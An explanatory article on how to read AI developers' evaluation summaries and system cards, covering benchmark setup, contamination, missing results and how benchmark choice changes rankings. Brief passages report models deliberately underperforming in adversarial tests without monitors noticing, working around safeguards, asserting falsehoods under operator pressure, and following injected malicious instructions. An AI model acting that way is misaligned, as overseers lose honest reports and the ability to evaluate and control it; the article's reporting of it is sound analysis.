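# Evaluation coverage and limitation disclosures for AI models: how to read what was tested and what was not

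## What an evaluation summary is

Companies that release AI models test them first and publish some of the results. An evaluation is any structured test of a model, such as a fixed set of questions, a red-teaming session (in which specialists try to draw harmful or faulty behaviour out of the model), or a study of people who attempt a task with the model's help. People use the same general-purpose model for coding, legal research, homework and much else, and no developer can test all of those uses in every language and for every risk. Evaluation coverage means which abilities, risks, languages and uses the developer tested, and how thoroughly.

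A coverage summary is the part of the developer's documents that lists the evaluations and their results. A limitation disclosure, often in the same document, states what the model does badly or what its evaluations cannot show. Most people who rely on these statements have no practical way to repeat the evaluations. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reports on its results page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* that running ten evaluations on a single model cost $8,708.20.

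### From a task to a number in a table

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scores 52.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks that require a model to do technical work in areas such as computational biology and physics simulation by typing commands into a computer.

Each task has four parts: a written instruction, a container (a sealed software environment with the files and programs the task needs), a suite of tests that checks the result, and a reference solution that shows one valid approach. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes these parts for an earlier version of the benchmark. Humans write the reference solutions, according to *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper behind version 2.0.

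A language model on its own only continues text. It produces one short fragment (a token), adds it to the preceding text, and repeats until it reaches a stopping point, according to the guidebook by Open Evals, an evaluation team at the AI company Hugging Face. To act on a computer, the model needs a second piece of software, the harness, which gives it the instruction, executes the commands it writes and returns the output. At the end, the test suite runs, and the attempt passes or fails.

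A model's results can vary between attempts, so Anthropic ran Opus 5 fifteen times on each task, for 990 trials in all. Its score of 52.3% means it passed about 518 of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports this score with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the average) of 1.6 to 2 points. The textbook formula √(p(1 − p)/n), with p = 0.523 and n = 990, gives 1.6 points. That formula assumes all 990 trials are independent, but fifteen attempts at the same task are not quite independent.

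The test setup is everything besides the model that affects a score: the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the token limit, the grader and the software. Here Anthropic used its own harness, Claude Code, in a stripped-down mode, and let the model think for as long as it could. The scores of the two newer models show how much the setup matters. The models have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and differ only in their safeguards, but on the same benchmark Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, which has the stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%.

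Elicitation is the effort that testers make to get a model's best performance. Developers have a strong incentive to fix poor elicitation in a test of coding skill, because it makes their product look worse than it is, but in a test of dangerous skills it makes the model look safer than it is. Anthropic found that refusals were lowering scores on some of its biological-weapons tests, so it took several of the published scores from an earlier version of the model that lacked the safety training.

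The summary table rounds the 52.3% to 52% and lists it beside 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a competing model from OpenAI. Anthropic took the 37% from a public leaderboard, whose testers had used OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI. The table's caption mentions only that competitors' figures come from system cards or leaderboards. The difference in software appears four pages later.

Three weeks later, the 52.3% appeared again in the launch table for Claude Opus 5.5, next to the new model's 66.4%. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, objected that Anthropic had left out the effort setting for the Opus 5 column. Without it, he argued, a reader cannot tell whether the new model is better or the old one was run at lower effort. He was most suspicious of the row for a sister benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, where the score doubles from 29.0% to 58.7%. The launch page does omit the setting, and a reader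 has to open a different model's system card, dated 1 September, to find it. That card includes both of the old figures, 52.3% and 29.0%, and gives the setting as maximum effort. If Anthropic reused those runs, as the matching decimals suggest, unequal effort does not explain the gap.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Terminal-Bench applies the term to single tasks, counting one as saturated when every model in every family of the latest generation solves it five times out of five. Version 4.0 leaves out two tasks for this reason and two more because their solutions had become public.

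Public solutions are a problem because they can lead to contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which makes a score partly reflect memory. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools on ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems drawn from papers posted in June 2026, the same month in which the model's training data ends. Anthropic notes the overlap and says it has not checked for contamination. Outsiders rarely can, because they do not have the training data. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. It had first written that it trained the model only on the public training questions from ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, but it had also trained on public test questions. The first version of the card also had a chart of scores on the public test set, and readers would have assumed that those questions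 were new to the model. Anthropic replaced the chart's scores with scores from a semi-private set that it had not trained on.

### Where summaries appear, and who reads them

The release announcement, a web page for customers and the press, reaches the most people. The benchmarks that a developer shows there are its headline benchmarks. Reporters write about them within hours. Franzen (2026) published *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* on release day. A headline benchmark is a weak basis for choosing a model. The first performance figure in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) is 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, higher than the 66.4% of the larger Opus 5.5. Yet on the same page Anthropic recommends Opus for complex work that needs careful judgment, and Sonnet for well-defined everyday tasks. A buyer who ranked the two by that benchmark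 would choose Sonnet for the complex work, against Anthropic's advice. The underlying issue is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Open Evals suggest reading any top score as "best on these samples", in the hope that the samples represent the wider ability.

A model card describes a model's uses, test results and limits. A system card also covers the safeguards around the model and is usually longer; the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs past 200 pages. System cards are read by safety researchers, specialist commentators, other developers and people who have to decide whether a model is fit for a sensitive use. Readers need to check which version the developer tested. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model run with more computation.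 It tests Pro separately only where it thinks the difference could matter.

Most numbers in a system card are first-party results, produced by the model's developer. Third-party results come from someone else, but the developer may be able to edit how they are reported. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced models, examined Opus 5.5 before release, with ten business days of access. METR drafted the summary of its findings for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording.

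Anthropic also publishes a risk report on a different schedule from its system cards. The report covers all the company's models and sets out the full argument about catastrophic risk, while each system card covers only what the new model changes. In the card for Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". The card gives part of the reasoning and refers readers to the August 2026 risk report for the full argument.

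Leaderboards, which let people compare models from several developers, have their own conventions. Artificial Analysis combines ten evaluations into one index, on which Opus 5.5 scores 58. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page takes its results from the benchmark's own leaderboard and lists only the best combination of model and harness for each model version. This is a reasonable way to show a model's best performance, but it is a poor guide to the results a customer will get with a different harness.

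### Tests that exist, and tests that a reader sees

A coverage summary can omit things the developer knows. It helps to distinguish four sets of tests: those that exist, those the developer ran, those it reported, and those it put in the headline. Readers see only the last two.

Nobody has a full list of the tests that exist, partly because many are private. As early as 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues found 405 datasets in use across the major papers on language models (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*).

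Only the developer knows which tests it ran, but published documents sometimes give hints. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi complained in November 2025 that Google's documents for Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly described tests and then withheld the results, and that Anthropic had done the same in several places. Wording can also be a hint. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that the model matches or beats two earlier ones on "all cyber evaluations we report in this system card". This claim covers only the reported tests, though it may also hold for any unreported ones.

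The set of reported evaluations changes from one release to the next. The contents list of Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 includes the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the web-search benchmark BrowseComp and the multilingual benchmark INCLUDE. The contents list of the September card for Fable 5.1 includes none of them. Anthropic may have stopped running them because they were saturated, or it may have run them and left them out. The contents lists are equally consistent with both explanations.

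The largest reduction in the number of tests comes between the reported tests and the headline. The July card has about forty tests in its capabilities chapter alone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* mentions only two in its opening lines, Frontier-Bench and GDPval-AA, both as benchmarks on which the model leads. Anthropic acknowledges in the same sentence that Opus 5 is behind another of its models on cybersecurity.

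### Limits of the model and limits of the evaluation

Some statements in a limitation disclosure are about the model itself. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When an operator's instructions tell it to assert something it knows to be false, it complies more often than they do if it judges that the falsehood would do little harm. A business can act on that by checking the model's output or choosing a different model.

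Some disclosed limitations concern the evaluation rather than the model. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training could run a covert influence campaign, and the model scored in the range that the company associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the campaign's targets were simulated people. The result is not evidence that the model is strong or weak at manipulation, so it would be a mistake to read it as a known weakness of the model.

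It is sometimes hard to tell which kind of limit affected a score. Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. Anthropic reviewed the failures and found valid solutions that had failed because the hidden tests accepted only one way of solving the task. Grading errors therefore account for some of the failures, though Anthropic does not estimate how many. A review of failures alone also cannot find wrong solutions that passed the tests, so any such solutions would still count as successes.

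### Model cards and HELM

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a model card, a record of one to two pages. They had in mind systems such as face recognition, where commercial products were already in use when researchers found that they failed more often on darker-skinned women. The card was to have nine sections, from the model's details and intended use to caveats and recommendations. Above all, they wanted results broken down by group, for instance by age and skin type together, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for some people. The intended readers included policymakers and the people affected by a model's decisions, as well as engineers.

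"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives two worked examples, one of them for a detector of smiling faces. The summary for a model with a single job like this fits on two pages. Language models have many uses, and by 2022 their developers were each testing on different things. Liang and colleagues at Stanford University measured the differences in a project called HELM. They chose 16 core scenarios, each a combination of task, subject area and language, and searched earlier publications for results from 30 prominent models. On average, a model had results for 17.9% of the scenarios, or about three of the 16. The original papers for two major models, Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no datasets in common. The HELM team then ran the models under uniform conditions and raised the average to 96.0%.

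These numbers describe the models of 2022 and don't show how much developers test now. The 17.9% figure measured overlap with a list that Liang and colleagues had drawn up themselves, and several of the scenarios on it had no earlier results at all. A model could therefore have had a low figure and still have been tested extensively elsewhere. The low average did show that buyers and researchers could not compare most models directly, because the results came from different tests or from the same test under different conditions. The team also asked evaluators to list what they had left out, and listed its own omissions first, such as every language other than English. Later work includes a 2025 survey of headline benchmarks and a draft on documentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

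## Listing what was tested, what was reported and what is missing

A 200-page system card is easier to judge as a table, which also shows the reader what is missing. Each row is an area: coding, mathematics, science, languages, cybersecurity, biology, bias, and the model's behaviour as an agent, working through a task on its own with software tools. The columns are the benchmark, its version, the score, the test setup and who ran the test. Filling a row can take more than one document. For example, the contents list of Claude Opus 5's card, from July 2026, does not include Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a reader has to take that result and its setup from Anthropic's September card for two later models. Many rows stay incomplete even after such a search.

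### Filling in the table

The version column matters because a reader who records only benchmark names could end up comparing scores from different tests. Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, has results for CursorBench 3.2.0 and GDPval-AA v2. The launch table for Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks later, has CursorBench 4.0 and GDPval-AA v2.1, according to Franzen.

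It also helps to record the date you read the document, because it may change after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and its change log had six entries by the end of that month. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, because it had misconfigured the original runs. It also removed a chart comparing models on one measure, to reduce confusion. Two people who drew up the table three weeks apart would have different numbers even if both copied them correctly.

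Each cell then gets one of four marks: number, statement in words, reference to another document, or absent. The table below applies these marks to the opening summaries of three system cards from September 2026.

| Area | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, mathematics, science | Words: gains over Opus 5 | Words: better than the previous versions on most tests | Absent |
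| Cybersecurity | Words: level with or ahead of two earlier models on every reported test | Words: four tests named, no scores | Words: reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold |
| Biology | Words: can help make known weapons, but not new ones | Words: the same judgement, held "with some uncertainty" | Absent |
| Bias | Words: about level with Opus 5 | Words: mixed results for a group of tests that includes bias | Absent |
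| Agent behaviour | Words: refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared | Number: worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | Number: about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,000 simulated tasks |
| Risk from misalignment | Words and reference: "low", as argued in the August 2026 risk report | Words and reference: "low", with the same report | Words and reference: better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, with details in a later section |

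The table has two numbers, and neither is a benchmark score. Most of the information in these summaries is in words. That is not necessarily evasive, since summaries are supposed to be short and some of the wording is unflattering. For example, Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 handles malicious requests as a coding and computer-use agent, without the extra safeguards applied to customers' traffic, and reports that the model came last. It also reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in conversations about surveillance and influence operations.

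A reader who marks a topic "absent" from a summary should search the body and appendices before marking it absent from the whole document. OpenAI's summary is a safety overview, so readers shouldn't expect it to cover mathematics. The omission of biology is less obvious, but the body of the card reports that OpenAI tested whether Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) on subjects that included biological risks.

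Cells that refer to another document need the same follow-up. For example, Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report in redacted form, so a reader who follows a reference to it may find gaps in the argument, and should record those in the cell too.

Some reported numbers come from single examples and aren't scores. In one example from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 was asked to cut loading times on every page of a web app and succeeded 39 times out of 40. The example gives no number for Opus 5, only the remark that it made smaller improvements and changed how the app behaved. The result shows that Opus 5.5 does this job reliably, but it shows little about other jobs, and readers can't calculate the improvement without a success rate for Opus 5. The same page reports that a tester moved 680,000 lines of code in under a day. That figure measures the size of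 the job, and there appears to have been only one attempt.

### What the wording commits a developer to

Anthropic says Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on the cybersecurity "evaluations we report". The sentence opens with the broader-sounding "Across our internal evaluation suite", but the phrase at the end limits the claim to published tests. Readers can check the claim against the card's cybersecurity results, where a single lower score for Opus 5.5 would make it false, but a tie would not.

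Anthropic writes in the card of 1 September that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on "almost all cyber evaluations we report", including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Those four are the only benchmarks listed under cyber capability in the card's contents. The exception must therefore be elsewhere, perhaps in the tests of safeguards, some of which also measure how well a model finds vulnerabilities. A reader should go through those pages to find it before repeating the claim.

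A comparative word such as "similarly" can cover a small decline. In its summary, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did "similarly or better" than Opus 5 on every reported test of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for a model in a web page or file that it will read. In the next sentence, Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The two sentences are compatible, but someone who read only the first would get too favorable an impression.

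When a developer reports that a threshold was not met, smaller or briefer effects may still have occurred. Anthropic's internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its research. This rules out a lasting doubling of speed caused by AI, but not a 50% increase or a doubling that lasted a few weeks.

Anthropic adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". The account from METR, one of the external testers, supports this wording but not a stronger claim. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It used five tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. It did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, and it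 did not assess the model's alignment. In the coverage table, METR therefore belongs in the "who ran it" column for AI research but not for alignment, although the launch page mentions external evaluators and the alignment audit in consecutive sentences.

### Comparing with the previous model

A finished table shows what a developer reported. To see what is missing, the reader has to compare it with something else, and the developer's previous card is the easiest place to start. The table below compares the contents lists of Anthropic's card for Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, and its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. Opus 5 belongs to a cheaper line of models, but the cards are dated less than six weeks apart and their chapters follow the same plan.

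| Area | In both cards | July only | September only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal; DeepSWE; FrontierCode | SWE-bench Verified; Frontier-Bench | FrontierSWE; Terminal-Bench 4.0; CursorBench |
| Mathematics | ArXivMath | IMO 2026; RiemannBench | None |
| Science | Six life-science tests | None | Terminal-Bench-Science; CritPT-Corrected |
| Languages | GMMLU; MILU | INCLUDE | None |
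| Cybersecurity | ExploitBench; OSS-Fuzz; Firefox 147; ExploitGym | CyScenarioBench; tests by the UK AI Security Institute | None |
| Biology (weapons risk) | Automated tests | None | Tests run with people |
| Bias | Political even-handedness; Bias Benchmark for Question Answering; election integrity | None | None |
| Agent behaviour | Malicious use; prompt injection; SHADE-Arena; LinuxArena | None | Rare deliberate actions; control over written reasoning |

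In the capabilities chapter, nine headings disappeared and five new ones appeared. A missing heading doesn't prove that a result is missing, since the test may be reported in the running text. But there is a second sign that results for BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, are missing, because its blocklist for web searches was also dropped. The July card ends with blocklists for BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, while the September card keeps only the one for Humanity's Last Exam.

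Two of the missing tests are surprising because Anthropic dropped them soon after reporting a leading result on one and adopting the other. The July announcement opened with Frontier-Bench, on which Anthropic said Opus 5 surpassed every other model and more than doubled its predecessor's score. CyScenarioBench was new to Anthropic's cards in July, according to Anthropic's own summary, and was gone by September.

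Comparing scores with the previous model is harder than comparing lists of tests. OpenAI warns that readers should not generally compare scores from older cards with the latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. The older models' scores in Astra's card may also come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. It is safer to take both scores from the same table in the newer card and use the older card only to find out which tests no longer appear.

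Even the results in a single table can favour the new model because of how the test was built. For one jailbreak test, OpenAI used prompts that attacking models had written to defeat its earlier models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score lower on it than Astra, which OpenAI notes was to be expected. Some of Astra's lead comes from the choice of prompts, because a new model will usually do better on prompts that an earlier model is known to fail. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in producing Astra's training data, which guards against Astra having practised on the test but does not remove the advantage it gets from the choice of prompts.

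### Comparing with rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models in the first days of September 2026. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, written for the newsletter Free Systems, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to compare these models and their recent predecessors. They gathered 22 model and system cards, totaling about 476,000 words, and tried to fit the useful parts of each onto a trading card. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Some documents consisted mainly of capability scores, while others were mostly about safety tests or the decision to release. Some developers reported dozens of tests and others a handful. xAI's Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with extensive documentation of this kind.

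Campsie and his co-authors concluded that two releases can both include long benchmark tables but provide little evidence for comparing them directly. Even when both report the same benchmark, the developers may have used different subsets of tasks or let the model think for different lengths of time. The online version, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, has grown to 28 models, including nine from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic and only two from Google. Readers can use it to quickly find which benchmarks two developers share, but they still have to check the original documents for the setup.

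*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compared published scores on seven general-purpose benchmarks for four leading models, three models of moderate size, and four Indian models. Only two of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, had a score from all three groups. The Indian developer Sarvam AI reports 90.6 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 98.6 on MATH-500. These are good results, but none of the four leading models has a published score on either test, so readers can't use them to measure how far Sarvam's model is behind the leaders.

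### How much headline benchmarks overlap

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted how often developers show the same tests in their release announcements. They chose 11 developers, using rankings on the voting site Chatbot Arena and the list of notable models in Stanford's AI Index. Seven were Western (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four were Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). For each of the developers' 139 model releases in 2025, the researchers read the main announcement and recorded by hand every benchmark it mentioned. For 27 releases, the announcement mentioned none. The researchers left out model cards, technical documentation and research papers. After merging small variants of the same benchmark, they had a list of 231 benchmarks.

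Of those 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Both percentages are widely quoted. The second is a share of benchmarks, not the share of models that had unique tests. The count covers only announcements, so someone may have run those 89 benchmarks more than once.

The 89 benchmarks that appeared in only one release are included in the 146 that only one developer used, so the two figures should not be added. The other 57 of the 146 appeared in two or more of a single developer's releases and allow a comparison between that developer's own models. The remaining 85 benchmarks appeared in announcements from at least two developers, and only about 17 of them in announcements from six or more.

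The share of benchmarks used by only one developer is higher when the list is split by region, at 70.3% among Western developers and 64.7% among Chinese ones. This is partly because a benchmark used by one Western and one Chinese developer counts as shared in the full list but as unshared in each regional list.

A share of benchmarks also gives an obscure test the same weight as a famous one. Baack and colleagues ranked popularity by √(d × r), where d is the number of developers that showed results for a benchmark and r is the number of releases that did. A test shown by one developer in 16 releases scores 4, while one shown by nine developers in a total of 16 releases scores 12. AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, came first, ahead of the science questions of GPQA Diamond and the coding test LiveCodeBench. Developers had a small set of benchmarks in common, and hardly any of them shared the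 many others. AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, the tenth-ranked benchmark in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. (These percentages fit a base of 94 announcements rather than 139, probably because the researchers counted different sizes of a model as one release.)

Baack and colleagues argue that this pattern arises because developers use headline benchmarks less as standard measurements than as flexible support for a story of progress that positions a product in the market. Their best evidence is how developers label the benchmarks. The creators of LiveCodeBench describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that showed it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes put it under reasoning, and xAI once put it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Differences between the models can't easily explain the varying labels, since the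 test is the same. A reader filling in the coverage table should therefore assign a benchmark to a row by its creators' description, not the developer's heading.

The researchers also found that developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to present their own models. Ten of those were OpenAI's. Criticism of a test seemed to have little effect on its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, yet more than 60% of that test's appearances in announcements came afterwards. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias, potential harms or safety, so anyone filling in the bias row has to check the model card.

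The overlap figures are weaker evidence for the marketing explanation than the labels are. The 139 releases included models that make images, audio or video, and a video test doesn't apply to a text-only model. Almost 72% of the benchmarks were no more than about three years old, so many had had little time to spread. Some of the fragmentation would exist even if every developer chose its tests only for their scientific value. The researchers also acknowledge that their data cover a single year and that one person sorted the benchmarks into categories, which the others then reviewed. Bohacek used to work at Google DeepMind, part of one of the companies studied. But the central count doesn't depend on the categories, and anyone can check it because the dataset is public.

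### Comparing with the advertised uses

A developer can match the test coverage of its last model card and of its rivals and still leave out a use that it is selling. Franzen says Opus 5.5 is aimed at long-running coding agents, research and professional knowledge work. The launch table covers each area with at least one named benchmark: Terminal-Bench, FrontierCode and CursorBench for coding, GDPval-AA for knowledge work, and Terminal-Bench-Science and Humanity's Last Exam for research. The headline coverage of these uses is therefore good, at least at the level of whole areas.

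There is less evidence for particular claims. In one example on the launch page, several Claude models each built a game from the same single prompt, and Opus 5.5 scored highest for graphics and polish. Only one tester made that comparison. A studio that wants to build games should mark the row for game building as "words", whatever the model scores on Terminal-Bench.

Developers often advertise language support only by implication. In both the July and the September card, Anthropic calls Claude multilingual, says that it usually answers in the user's language, and adds that "Output quality varies by language". The last remark is a limitation disclosure, but without numbers it doesn't tell readers whether their own language is one of the weak ones. The place to look is the multilingual tests, of which the September contents list has two and July's had three. A single average over many languages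 wouldn't answer the question, so readers need the result for their own language. If the card doesn't give it, the cell is absent for their purpose, even though the card has a number.

### Why a result may be missing

Agarwal and Jain write that "not reported" can mean the developer did not run the test, ran it without disclosing the result, left the result out for strategic reasons, or considered the test inapplicable. They do not choose between these explanations because there is not enough public information to do so. Of the 12 organisations that India's government supports to build models, only Sarvam AI published results across several areas. Some of the others may have working models that nobody has tested publicly, so readers cannot judge the quality of those models from the missing scores.

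For the largest developers there is more to go on, because they publish often and sometimes give reasons.

OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests from the Astra card, explaining that recent models had saturated them. Readers can check such an explanation against the last published scores; it is plausible if the previous model scored near the top. Published scores also give some idea of which tests will be dropped next. On OpenAI's current test of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which leaves little room for a successor to improve. Benchmarks can saturate in weeks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, in the summer of 2026. Free Systems lists GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at 99.9.

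**Replacement by a harder test.** When a test saturates, a developer usually replaces it with another. OpenAI introduced Production Benchmarks, sets of difficult conversations modelled on real use, because its standard safety tests had become relatively saturated. If a new test appears in the same area when an old one disappears, replacement is the likely explanation. In Anthropic's coding chapter, Terminal-Bench 4.0 appeared when Frontier-Bench disappeared. Replacement doesn't explain why INCLUDE disappeared from the languages chapter, because no new test was added there. As Campsie and colleagues point out, harder tests help to separate the leading models but interrupt the comparison with earlier ones. A developer can restore much of that comparison by running one model on both versions. OpenAI did this when it updated its alignment tests in late September, keeping Astra's original results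 in the body of the card and adding the results on the new versions in an appendix.

Cost can stop a university group from running a test, but it is a poor explanation for a gap in a large developer's card, particularly if more expensive tests are still there. A run of ARC-AGI-3 cost $20,700 for Opus 5 and $25,100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, more than twice what Artificial Analysis spent on ten evaluations of Opus 5.5. In September, Anthropic kept a section on ARC-AGI but dropped INCLUDE, a question-and-answer test that is almost certainly far cheaper.

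Staff time is a more serious constraint than computing. In its July card, Anthropic says it may omit laborious studies for models that do not advance the state of the art, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. Its example is the uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The contents lists are consistent with that policy. The biology section for Opus 5 has only automated tests, while the one for the more capable Mythos 5.1 also has tests run with people. A reason the developer gives in advance and then follows is much better evidence than one it gives after a critic has noticed the gap.

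Developers have good reasons to keep some details of weapons and hacking tests secret. The typical sign of secrecy is a test that the developer describes without giving the result, a practice that thezvi complained about even though he said he understood the reasons. Secrecy is a believable explanation when the subject is dangerous and an outside tester has seen the result, but much less so for a multilingual exam.

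A result may be missing because of a technical failure. OpenAI's misconfigured HealthBench runs produced wrong numbers, which it later replaced. If OpenAI had noticed the problem a day before release, it might well have published the card without those results. Readers can seldom tell when a technical failure is the reason, but an updated card that adds the missing result would be good evidence.

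A missing result sometimes means the model scored poorly, as critics tend to assume, but developers do publish bad news. OpenAI writes in its overview that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that in some adversarial tests Astra deliberately underperformed without its monitors noticing. Anthropic put Opus 5.5's low refusal rate in the executive summary. These examples can't show how often developers withhold poor results, because nobody outside a company can count the results it keeps private.

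A missing score is more worrying if the developer would have published a good one. Suppose that 30% of a developer's scores are poor, and that it publishes 90% of its good scores and 50% of its poor ones. Of every 100 scores, it leaves out 7 good ones and 15 poor ones, so a missing score has a 68% chance of being poor. If the developer has instead retired the test and would not have published any score, the chance stays at 30%. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. It is more reasonable to suspect a poor score when the developer reported the test for its last model, rivals still report it, scores are well below the maximum, and no similar test has replaced it.

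CyScenarioBench meets some of these conditions. Anthropic had only just adopted it, and the September contents list includes no new cyber benchmark. But Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as its strongest models yet for cybersecurity, which makes a poor result on one cyber test less likely. If Opus 5's July score was already close to the ceiling, saturation is the natural explanation for the missing result. Otherwise, the cell should read "absent, reason unknown" until Anthropic explains why or someone else runs the test.

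## How the choice of benchmarks changes a comparison

A missing result matters most when it would have changed which model looks better. Suppose model A leads model B by 2 points on five benchmarks and trails by 3 points on three others. A's average lead over all eight is (5 × 2 − 3 × 3)/8 = 0.125 points.

A developer with room for three benchmarks in its announcement can make 56 different tables from these eight, all with correct numbers. In ten of them, A wins all three benchmarks and leads by 2 points on average. In thirty, A wins two and B wins one, so A leads by a third of a point. In fifteen, A wins one and B wins two, so B leads by 1.33 points. In the last one, B wins all three and leads by 3 points. In total, A leads in 40 tables and B leads in 16.

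Larger tables don't settle the matter, as a count for every size makes clear.

| Benchmarks shown | Possible tables | A ahead | B ahead | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| 3 | 56 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 10 | 30 |
| 6 | 28 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out one of the eight benchmarks at a time gives eight tables of seven benchmarks. B leads in the five tables that omit a benchmark A wins. The order changes because the two models have different strengths. If A led by 0.125 points on each of the eight benchmarks, its average lead would be the same, but it would lead in every table drawn from them.

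### Subsets, rules and weights

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compares a benchmark table to an election in which the models are candidates, the benchmarks are voters and the scores are votes. Whoever makes the comparison chooses which benchmarks to include and a rule for combining their scores into a single ranking. Either choice can reverse the order of two models.

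Three common rules for ranking models across benchmarks are the mean score, the mean rank (the average of a model's ranks on the individual benchmarks) and the number of wins. These rules can produce different rankings even when the benchmarks are the same.

| Case | Mean score | Mean rank (lower is better) | Number of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leads by 2 points on five, B by 3 points on three | A, by 0.125 | A, 1.375 to 1.625 | A, 5 to 3 |
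| B's lead on its three benchmarks grows to 4 points | B, by 0.25 | A, 1.375 to 1.625 | A, 5 to 3 |
| Original scores, with a model C added | A, by 0.125 | B, 1.625 to 1.75 | A, 5 to 3 |

A mean score counts a point on every benchmark equally, so a few large gaps can outweigh many small ones. Mean rank ignores the size of the gaps, but it depends on which other models are in the table. Model A beats model B on five of the eight benchmarks, so A has the better mean rank when only those two are compared. Model C comes last on those five and between B and A on the other three. Adding C to the table moves A from second to third on three benchmarks and leaves B's ranks unchanged. B then has the better mean rank, although neither model's scores have changed.

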